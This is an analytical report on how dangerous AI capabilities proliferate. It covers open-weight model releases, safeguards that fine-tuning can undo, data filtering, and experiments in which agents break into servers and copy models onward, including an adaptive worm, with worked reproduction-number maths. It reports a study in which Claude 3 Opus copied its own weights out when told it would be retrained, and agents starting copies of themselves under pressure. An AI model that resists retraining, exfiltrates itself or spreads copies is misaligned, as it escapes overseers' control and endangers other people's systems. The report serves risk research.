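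Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce today and the cost falls threefold a year. A company with $1 billion can afford it now, a company with $10 million can afford it in about two years, and an individual with $10,000 can afford it in a little over eight. By then, the larger company's $1 billion will buy as much effective training as $10 trillion would today. The gap between that company and the individual may be even wider, because the biggest developers keep raising their budgets. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training computation for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year.

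The richest developers will usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these developers could use their lead to warn governments and build defences with their stronger models before weaker actors catch up. For example, a company might find and fix software flaws before cheaper models can exploit them.

This can fail in several ways. Developers may not notice what their models can do until many people are using them. Some dangerous capabilities may also come from specialist models that are cheap to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3. Where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago for reading handwritten digits, the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up.

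More importantly, being ahead is only useful if a better model can stop what a worse one can do. Many harms require a fixed level of ability, so a group that reaches the level needed to design a dangerous pathogen can do so however far ahead the leaders are. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The performance effect therefore does not refute premise 1, though it may give the world some time to prepare.

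### Proliferation by default

If costs keep falling, keeping a dangerous model secret only delays the spread of its capabilities. The thesis of *proliferation by default* is that, unless governments intervene, small groups will eventually be able to afford any dangerous capability that AI reaches, even if nobody releases a model. Falling costs also increase the number of companies that own such models, and a theft from any one of them is enough for a model to spread.

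Supporters of the thesis compare AI with cryptography. During the Second World War, breaking enemy codes required expensive machines, and for decades afterwards Western governments did most of the serious research in secret. In the 1970s academics independently discovered public-key encryption, which British government mathematicians had already found. Early personal computers were too slow to make much use of it, but by the early 1990s people could download PGP, a free program for encrypting email. In 2000 the United States relaxed most of its export controls on encryption.

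AI models closely resemble encryption programs in some respects. Both are information, costly to create but almost free to copy. In both cases, cheaper hardware let ordinary people use a published idea, businesses wanted the technology, and independent discovery made secrecy less useful.

But training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power as well as knowledge, whereas someone who understood public-key encryption could write a working program. The necessary chips come from very few suppliers, which gives governments a means of control that they never had over encryption. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

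Encryption also has something like a performance ceiling. A home user with a good program gets protection that even a rich government cannot break by spending more on computers, so the public caught up almost completely. AI has shown no such general ceiling, so the leaders may stay ahead for much longer.

The most important difference is that encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so society could lose control of it and be better off. If cheap code-breaking had spread instead, it would have exposed bank accounts and state secrets. The history of cryptography is therefore decent evidence that controls on useful software tend to fail, but no evidence that the world would cope with software mainly useful for attack. It is also only one case. Nuclear weapons have stayed confined to a few states for eighty years, partly because of treaties and the difficulty of making fissile material.

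### What remains expensive

Using the best models has become more expensive even as older capabilities have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models grew and did more reasoning for each answer. About half of the progress on the science test came with higher spending. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a reasoning test.

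At such prices, most people could not afford a dangerous capability when it first appears, but falling costs would limit the delay before they could. If costs fall by a factor of three each year, a capability that starts out ten times as expensive takes only 2.1 years longer to reach any given price.

Shortages can also slow the fall in cost. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. In 2026 AI data centres also made memory chips scarce, which raised the prices of phones and computers. To run a large model, a home computer needs memory more than anything else.

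A moderate rise in hardware prices would only briefly delay the fall in the cost of a given capability. If the hardware for running a model became 30 per cent more expensive, algorithms improving at Tadepalli's central rate would offset the increase in a little over three months. A longer hardware shortage would have a larger effect, especially on the number of cheap devices that could each run an instance.

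A more lasting obstacle is that many dangerous tasks need more than a model. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $600,000 pays for expertise. If AI made the expertise free, the attack would still cost $400,000 for equipment, materials and people able to use them, unless robots made that work cheaper too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, but its 1993 anthrax attack failed because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. A knowledgeable AI could have pointed out that mistake, but the cult would still have had to grow and spread a lethal strain.

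Premise 1 is therefore most plausible for cyberattacks, which require little besides knowledge and computation. It is less certain for biological weapons, which also require laboratory skill. It is weakest for nuclear weapons, because no improvement in software removes the need for plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

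## Open-weight models and the loss of recall

A company that publishes a capable model's weights may give strangers most of what they need for cyberattacks. It also loses control over the model. Premise 2, that dangerous systems spread to many actors and nobody can recall them, therefore depends on which models companies release openly and whether any safeguard in the weights survives once other people can change them.

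### What a host can do

Suppose a customer uses a model on a company's servers to prepare an attack on a hospital network. A separate program can screen each request and block the answer before it leaves the server. Staff can search the logs, notice that harmless-looking questions from several accounts add up to a plan, and ban those accounts. If the customer has found a way around the safeguards, engineers can fix the weakness for every user at once. If the model proves more dangerous than the company thought, it can withdraw the model the same day.

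None of this works on a copy that someone else runs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, reported in July 2026 that developers who release weights lose these options permanently (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

A developer can still publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but users have to choose to install it. People update a web browser to protect themselves from attack, but a flaw that lets a model help with attacks endangers other people. Anyone who wants that help has good reason to keep the old version.

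Hosted models are not secure either. Users find ways past the safeguards, banned customers return under new names, and a thief could copy the weights. A rival can also distil a hosted model into an open one. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable model.

A company that hosts a model can limit how long a failure lasts, unless the capability itself leaks out in one of these ways. If 1,000 people discover a way past the safeguards and the company closes it after a week, the exposure is about 19 actor-years, compared with 1,000 actor-years every year if the same people hold an unguarded copy.

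### Copies and altered versions

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a cheap portable hard drive. The developer's download count is a poor guide to how many copies exist, because people can pass copies on through other websites or by hand. A single download may also supply a thousand servers, and someone's automated script may download the same file a hundred times.

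Suppose a developer could identify 1,000 people with copies of a model's weights and ask them to delete the files, and each had a 99 per cent chance of complying. The probability that no copy survived would be 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. A single surviving copy would be enough to restart distribution.

Users also modify the models they download. They compress a model to fit a smaller machine, train it further on their own documents, blend it with a related model or remove its safeguards, and other people may then modify the result again. Any change to the weights gives the file a different digital fingerprint, so a search for exact copies of the original would miss these versions.

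Licences offer little control over how open-weight models are used. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model. Some companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot, but the licence's conditions do not apply to internal use. Even a much stricter licence would be hard to enforce when nobody outside an organisation can see how it uses the model.

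However, anyone who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 at a useful speed takes a server with many expensive chips, so most individuals would have to rent access from a hosting company. These companies can screen requests, ban customers and stop offering the model, which gives them some control over casual users but none over a criminal group or government with its own servers. Their control will shrink as it becomes cheaper to run a model of a given capability.

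### How far open models trail

Raschka's estimate that the best open-weight model is 93 days behind closed models depends on the counting method. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights become public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and the 29 days from then to 3 December bring the total to 93. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. Earlier leading models ranged from 71 days behind for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

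The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests.

Tests of dangerous abilities matter more to the many-instance argument than general scores do. In July 2026, AISI reported results from 70 short hacking tasks and from simulated company networks that a model had to attack without help. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it did as well as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

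Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its figure is close to the other estimates. The newest evaluation, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with a model that Anthropic released in June.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
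|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking of simulated networks | About 5 months |

AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held while the open models had improved. They improved steeply. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American evaluation in July, when leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Five months later, Kimi K3's successor matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither model completed AISI's hardest one.

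Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

If a capability is dangerous at some fixed level, a constant lag between closed and open models only determines when it can no longer be recalled. At present, that point seems to come about half a year after a company first releases a closed model with the capability, provided that somebody keeps releasing open models near the frontier. Defenders may have somewhat longer, since companies can use their strongest models privately before releasing them.

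### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Developers who want to publish weights have to put their safeguards into the model itself. The most common method is refusal training, which shows a model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining. The model learns to decline these requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them remains. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues that describes this training as a "wrapper" around abilities that further training can quickly revive. Anyone with the weights can do that further training.

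*Tamper-resistant training* is meant to make such retraining fail. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker trying to restore the dangerous ability and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. Another version, *circuit breaking*, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods with a few hundred updates to the weights or fewer. Even retraining on harmless text soon undid circuit breaking, so a business adapting a model to its own work could remove that safeguard by accident.

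A developer can instead remove dangerous material before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about biological threats. A program flagged every document that contained suspicious terms. The strictest filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

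The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Multiple-choice tests can be misleading, because a model could score 46 per cent on the original set by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and ran another test that did not show the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

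The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much tampering as the other defences. They resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant biology. This attack took only 17 hours on two powerful chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can stop a casual tinkerer, but not how the models would fare against a group willing to spend $100,000.

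Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models performed well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody who can find the documents could read them. That is a good reply when one passage contains the answer, but a weaker one for an agent that can read hundreds of papers and combine them into a plan, which a model with 6.9 billion weights could hardly do.

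### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model and against a different danger, hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company noticed the model's hacking ability rising during development. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept ordinary programming.

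The company's test used real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version on 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

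Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. How much this matters depends on the attack. If an attacker needed five exploits in a row, each as hard as the test tasks and independent of the rest, the chance of success would fall from 61 to 35 per cent. If exploiting any one of three such flaws were enough, it would fall only from 99.9 to 99.3 per cent. Attackers can often choose their target, so the second calculation will frequently be more realistic.

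Filtering probably worked better in *Deep Ignorance* because threat-related biology is a fairly separate body of knowledge, whereas finding and exploiting software flaws is mostly programming. Removing the rest of Kimi's hacking ability might also have removed much of the coding ability that customers wanted. Filtering has so far been a weak safeguard against cyberattacks, the area where premise 1 is strongest.

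### Testing the worst version

If no safeguard in the weights is reliable, a developer can test what the model could do without any. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it to use web browsing and to do tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into systems prepared for the contest.

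The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Both results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a better test than measuring how often a model refuses, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. OpenAI's researchers were also more skilled and better equipped than most attackers. But a release is permanent, while training methods and tools keep improving. An attacker in 2030 may be able to make the same weights more dangerous than OpenAI could in 2025, so a developer needs some margin between the capabilities of the most dangerous version it can build and the level it considers unacceptable.

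### The release debate

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argue that some models likely to appear in the near future may be too dangerous to release openly. They accept that openness has benefited software, but their argument concerns models more capable than those of 2023. Attackers could remove such a model's safeguards, train it to do new harmful things and study it to find weaknesses that closed models share. A developer who discovered the danger after release could not recall the model.

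Seger and colleagues also argue that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways. They could give outside researchers special access, pay people who find flaws, release a model in stages and let the public take part in decisions about it.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues agree that developers cannot monitor or withdraw open models. But they argue that a case against release needs evidence of *marginal risk*, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a search engine already supplies the same dangerous instructions, a model that repeats them adds little risk. They say an analysis should also consider existing defences and how easily society could build new ones. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had not shown marginal risk in this way.

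The two papers can both be right, since one calls for evidence about the models of 2024 and the other warns about stronger ones. They differ more over what to do when evidence is missing. A developer can later release a model it wrongly withheld, but can never recall one it wrongly released. This favours some delay, although withholding a safe model also does harm until it is released. Moonshot AI offered its model through its own services from October 23, according to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so outsiders had only 12 days to look for dangerous abilities before the weights came out.

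Releasing a model's weights has substantial benefits. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and nobody else can change or withdraw the hospital's copy. Competition also lowers prices. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who use their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves without a signal.

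Special access for researchers could not give the hospital privacy or let the farmers work without a network. But neither the hospital nor the farmers seem to need a model that can break into company networks. Ordinary users would keep most of the benefits of open models if developers withheld only the few most dangerous ones. Researchers and people who defend computer systems would lose more, because they have the most use for models near the frontier.

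Moonshot argues that open models can aid defence by helping people check old software that rarely gets a security review. It also says it does not want open models to extend the absolute limits of hacking ability. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7 per cent on the exploit test, more than the released Kimi. If that is right, releasing Kimi added little risk in this respect, whatever its score.

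Experience so far gives some support to the advocates of release. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach the hacking ability that Anthropic announced with Mythos in April 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) repeats an earlier argument that little had visibly changed more than a month after that release. He thought that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have accelerated existing trouble without causing a new kind of disaster.

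Lambert was less comfortable by the end of October, after a wave of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert still largely held the earlier view, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack and companies were working hard on repairs, but doubted that "fine" was the right word for the upheaval ahead. A month or two is a short trial, and many attacks are discovered late. The period is evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but much weaker evidence about a slow rise in damage or about biological weapons, which can't be fixed with a patch.

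### When a small added risk matters

Even if releasing a model adds only a tiny risk per user, the total may be too large when there are many users. Suppose a release gives a million people a dangerous capability four months before they would otherwise have had it. That adds about 333,000 person-years of access. If the capability raises each person's chance of causing a catastrophe by one in ten million per year, the added risk is 3.3 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent if the increase is one in a billion. The increase should be a net figure, which could be negative if the model helps defenders prevent more harm than it causes.

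As with Sotos's P, a safe record could hardly show in time which of these two rates is right. Ruling out a rate of one in ten million with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million actor-years without a catastrophe, or 30 years with the million people holding the capability. Kapoor and colleagues are right to ask for evidence, but for rare disasters it has to come from measurable steps towards a disaster, such as how much a model improves a novice's success at a dangerous task.

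Comparing each new open model only with the best existing one can hide a large total increase in danger. If each release raises the danger by 10 per cent, its developer can truthfully say that it adds little, but after ten releases the danger is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2023, would show the total increase.

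But the latest baseline is the correct one for a developer deciding whether holding back would help. If a rival will publish an equally capable model a month later, holding back avoids only one month of exposure, about 83,000 actor-years in the example, and the avoided risk is 0.8 per cent instead of 3.3. If an equal model is already public, holding back achieves almost nothing. Holding back has its largest effect before the first release of a dangerous capability, and only if every developer able to release it does the same.

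## AI that copies itself

An open-weight model that could install working copies of itself on other people's machines would be even harder to recall, because any copy left behind could replace the deleted ones.

### What counts as a copy

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) strictly defines self-replication for AI agents. An agent self-replicates only if it "autonomously deploys a complete, functional replica of itself" onto other machines without human supervision, and the replica must include the weights, the application code and the software needed to run them.

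An agent also needs a *harness*, the program that connects its model to tools. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria et al., 2025) also requires that replication persist and work in different computing environments. The models tested in the paper had trouble retaining context and making decisions in groups.

In most experiments, researchers tell the agent to copy itself. Success demonstrates *capability*, but it is not evidence of *propensity*, which is how likely the agent is to try without being told. Many experiments also give the agent a second machine, and copying software onto a machine one already controls is routine work for an engineer. To spread against people's wishes, an agent also has to gain new machines by breaking into them or paying for them.

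### Copying onto a machine already provided

Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether 32 AI systems could copy themselves onto a machine they already had access to, and 11 succeeded. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one open-weight model with 32 billion weights succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts.

In the same year, Black and colleagues published RepliBench, which separately tests the skills an AI needs to copy itself: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's control, setting them up on a computer and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on only 7 per cent of them would score just above 50 per cent. To replicate, an agent must also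 succeed at every stage in the same run. With a 50 per cent chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 6 per cent of the time.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". It treats the result from Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for the capability and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. That is a fair reading of the 2025 experiments. Neither of them required an agent to break into a machine and then copy itself there, but two experiments in 2026 did.

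### Taking over the next machine

Air and colleagues, most of them at the research group Palisade, gave an agent a single instruction to break into another server, copy a model and its harness there, and start the model. They counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered questions. Some models refused the task in many runs, so the success rate depends heavily on whether refusals count as failures.

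| Model doing the copying | Model copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 install Alibaba's open-weight Qwen instead of a copy of itself, because Anthropic keeps Opus's weights on its own servers. If Opus set up a hundred copies of Qwen this way, those copies would carry out the next round of attacks at Qwen's success rate.

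The 81 per cent figure is more useful as a forecast of what open-weight models will do when they become as capable as Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, reached only 6 per cent. AISI's December comparison suggests that the best open-weight models have already overtaken Opus 4.6 at hacking. But an attacker would find far fewer machines that can run a model as large as Kimi K3 than can run a small Qwen model.

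Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States and set up a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

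This chain shows that repeated replication is possible, but one success says little about how often it would work. In a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 per cent on the first hop to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third, though the targets also changed. The researchers' software usually started each new round. When the agents also had to start the rounds themselves, 3 of 48 runs succeeded.

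The targets were deliberately weak. Each had one easy flaw, no defensive software and a suitable chip, and the agent knew in advance where to find it. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a much less alarming result in a company with even moderate monitoring. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious.

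That objection is strong for an ordinary office network, where a 119-gigabyte transfer (the size of the larger Qwen model) would stand out. It is weaker for companies that run AI models, because they routinely move files of this size. Those companies also own most of the machines that a replicator could use.

Most failures came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19 per cent. Agents typically ran out of space in their context window, or the transfer timed out. Better harnesses could probably fix many of these faults without improving the model.

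*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a harness can add to a small model's abilities. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The worm in this study used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. Earlier studies had considered such models too weak for this work. Guan and colleagues suspected that small models mainly lacked technical knowledge, so they built a harness that supplied relevant information at each step and kept a record of what the agent had found.

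The researchers set up an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and gave the machines security weaknesses common in real companies. They released the worm on this network 15 times, for seven days each. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. Its copies reached between five and six generations from the first machine on average, and seven at most.

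Some of the 20.4 were only partial copies. When the worm captured a machine with a graphics chip, it installed the model there. Weaker machines received only the agent program and sent their queries to a captured machine that could run the model. Defenders could therefore disable many infected devices by finding the few that ran the model, but they would have to find every machine running it.

Computer worms already spread without AI. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, and NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage later that year. Both exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. By contrast, Guan and colleagues' worm can devise a different attack for each machine, so patching one flaw does not stop it. It also read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws published after its model's training had ended.

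### A model on television boxes

Both worms needed at least some machines with powerful graphics chips, which are a small minority of the computers on the internet. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman, both researchers at Anthropic, investigated whether much cheaper devices would be enough.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers bought 15 Android television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, for about $55 apiece. No single box could hold Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion weights, so the researchers split it across all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second, at which speed a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. The researchers installed the model themselves, so the experiment tested the hardware and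 did not test whether the model could copy itself.

In another test, a model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Unfamiliar devices are a serious obstacle for an AI that copies itself, because each may need different software and settings. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

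The replication test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 directed the copying and reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. No other open-weight model completed the whole process.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. He pointed out that the researchers' software launched the programs, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

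Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that they call the result an upper bound on real-world success because of the missing login. They also acknowledge that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. According to 华尔街见闻, the model that GLM-5.2 installed on those devices had only 8 billion weights. Switching off the separate server would have stopped the spread.

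Kurtzer is therefore right that GLM-5.2 did not replicate itself. Zhou and Freeman themselves write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The complaint that the researchers told the programs to spread is less important, because a criminal would give the same instruction. It matters only if the worry is that an AI would start copying itself without being told to.

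The researchers roughly estimate that models with at most 30 billion weights will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. Even if they are right, a small model would have passed a test on machines that were easy to break into, and it would still have to run on the devices it captured. If making one copy required 50,000 tokens of output, a model producing 0.39 tokens a second would need about a day and a half. That is consistent with the researchers' expectation that the number of copies would take days to double.

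Such devices could also supply only a modest amount of computing. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, largely cheap television boxes and routers, had more than two million members at its peak. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' estimate that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with a combined output equal to roughly 40 H100 chips. Renting 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. An attacker with money could do that instead, but hijacked devices have the advantage that no hosting company can switch them off.

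### When copies outnumber removals

Whether a replicator spreads or dies out depends on its *reproduction number*, R, the average number of working copies that one replicator makes before somebody removes it. If R is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last, and the population eventually dies out. If R is above 1, the population can grow until it runs out of targets or defenders bring R down.

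In the simplest case, the average number of new copies each copy makes is R = a × s, where a is the number of attempts a copy makes before it is removed and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. At a success rate of 6 per cent, each copy needs 17 attempts to bring R above 1. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33 per cent, it needs four. Import AI (2026) puts the success rate of a full attack by another AI worm at about 37 per cent, at which three attempts would be enough.

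These rates leave out refusals. On the third hop of the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 78 per cent of runs. Counting those runs as failures lowers the success rate to 1.4 per cent, and R then exceeds 1 only after 71 attempts. But someone who wanted to release a worm could train the refusals away, so the rates that leave out refusals are a better guide to deliberate attacks.

Time might not be much of an obstacle. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. A copy that survived for 10 days and made one attempt an hour would make 240 attempts. If 6 per cent of those succeeded, R would be about 14.

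The calculation assumes that the copy has 240 vulnerable, suitable machines within reach and knows where they are, as the agents in the experiment did. If only one machine in a thousand were suitable, a copy would have to examine an average of nearly 17,000 machines to make one successor. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with the right chips is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test that step.

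Guan and colleagues' worm had to find its own way through a network, and its results give a rough idea of R under favourable conditions. If every generation grew at the same rate, an R of 1.5 would produce about 20 copies in five generations, close to the worm's average of 20.4. R was probably higher at first and lower later, as the worm ran out of machines. This estimate comes from a small network full of known weaknesses, so it may not hold on the internet.

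A replicator can also die out by bad luck when R is above 1. Let q be the probability that the line starting from one copy eventually dies out. If that copy makes k further copies, the line ends only if all k of their lines end, which has probability q^k. Suppose that k varies from copy to copy according to a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events, with an average of R. Averaging q^k over all values of k then gives

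q = e^(−R(1 − q))

When R is 1.5, the smallest solution is q = 0.42, so a single release dies out 42 per cent of the time. The probability that ten independent releases all die out is 0.42^10, or about 0.02 per cent. This is another example of the many-instance problem, since one release has only a 58 per cent chance of succeeding, but if ten people try, at least one is almost certain to succeed.

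Real copies may vary more than the Poisson distribution assumes. A few might land in networks full of weak machines while most find nothing to attack. If k follows a geometric distribution, which allows for more variation, the chance of dying out is 1/R. With an R of 1.5, a single release fails 67 per cent of the time, and ten independent releases all fail 1.7 per cent of the time. But releases of the same worm would not be independent, since a defence that worked against one would probably work against the others.

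Even a replicator with an R below 1 can do some damage. One release leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies in total, counting the original, so an R of 0.9 leads to ten. That limits the harm from one release, though repeated releases would add more.

How fast copies spread depends on both R and how long each generation takes. With a doubling time of three days, one copy becomes about 1,000 in 30 days, few enough to overlook among the world's ordinary malware, and about a million in 60 days if nothing intervenes. Growth may end earlier if the machines run out. A replicator that needed 15 television boxes per copy would use up a pool of two million boxes after about 51 days.

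To stop the growth, defenders have to prevent at least 1 − 1/R of the new copies that would otherwise appear, by securing devices or removing copies sooner. For an R of 1.5, that is one third. This share could rise if the replicator improves as it spreads. If notes from earlier copies raised overall success by the same proportion as in Zhou and Freeman's setup task, where success rose from 45 to 84 per cent, R would go from 1.5 to 2.8 and defenders would have to prevent 64 per cent of new copies.

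### Would an AI start copying itself?

In all these calculations, somebody could have started the replicator deliberately. An agent might also start copying itself unprompted, but the evidence for that is mixed.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* tested 21 agents in simulated workplaces without directly telling them to replicate. Air and colleagues report that more than half tried to do so under operational pressure when they had access to a computer cluster. In a related test, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), agents had to keep an AI service running while an automated process periodically shut down parts of it. An engineer given that task might well start extra copies too. Starting copies could cause trouble if the agent ignored resource limits, but it does not show that the agent wanted to survive.

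Greenblatt and colleagues tested a model in conflict with its developer. They trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When the model had an opportunity to copy its weights out, it did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. These situations were artificial, and copying weights out is only one step in replication.

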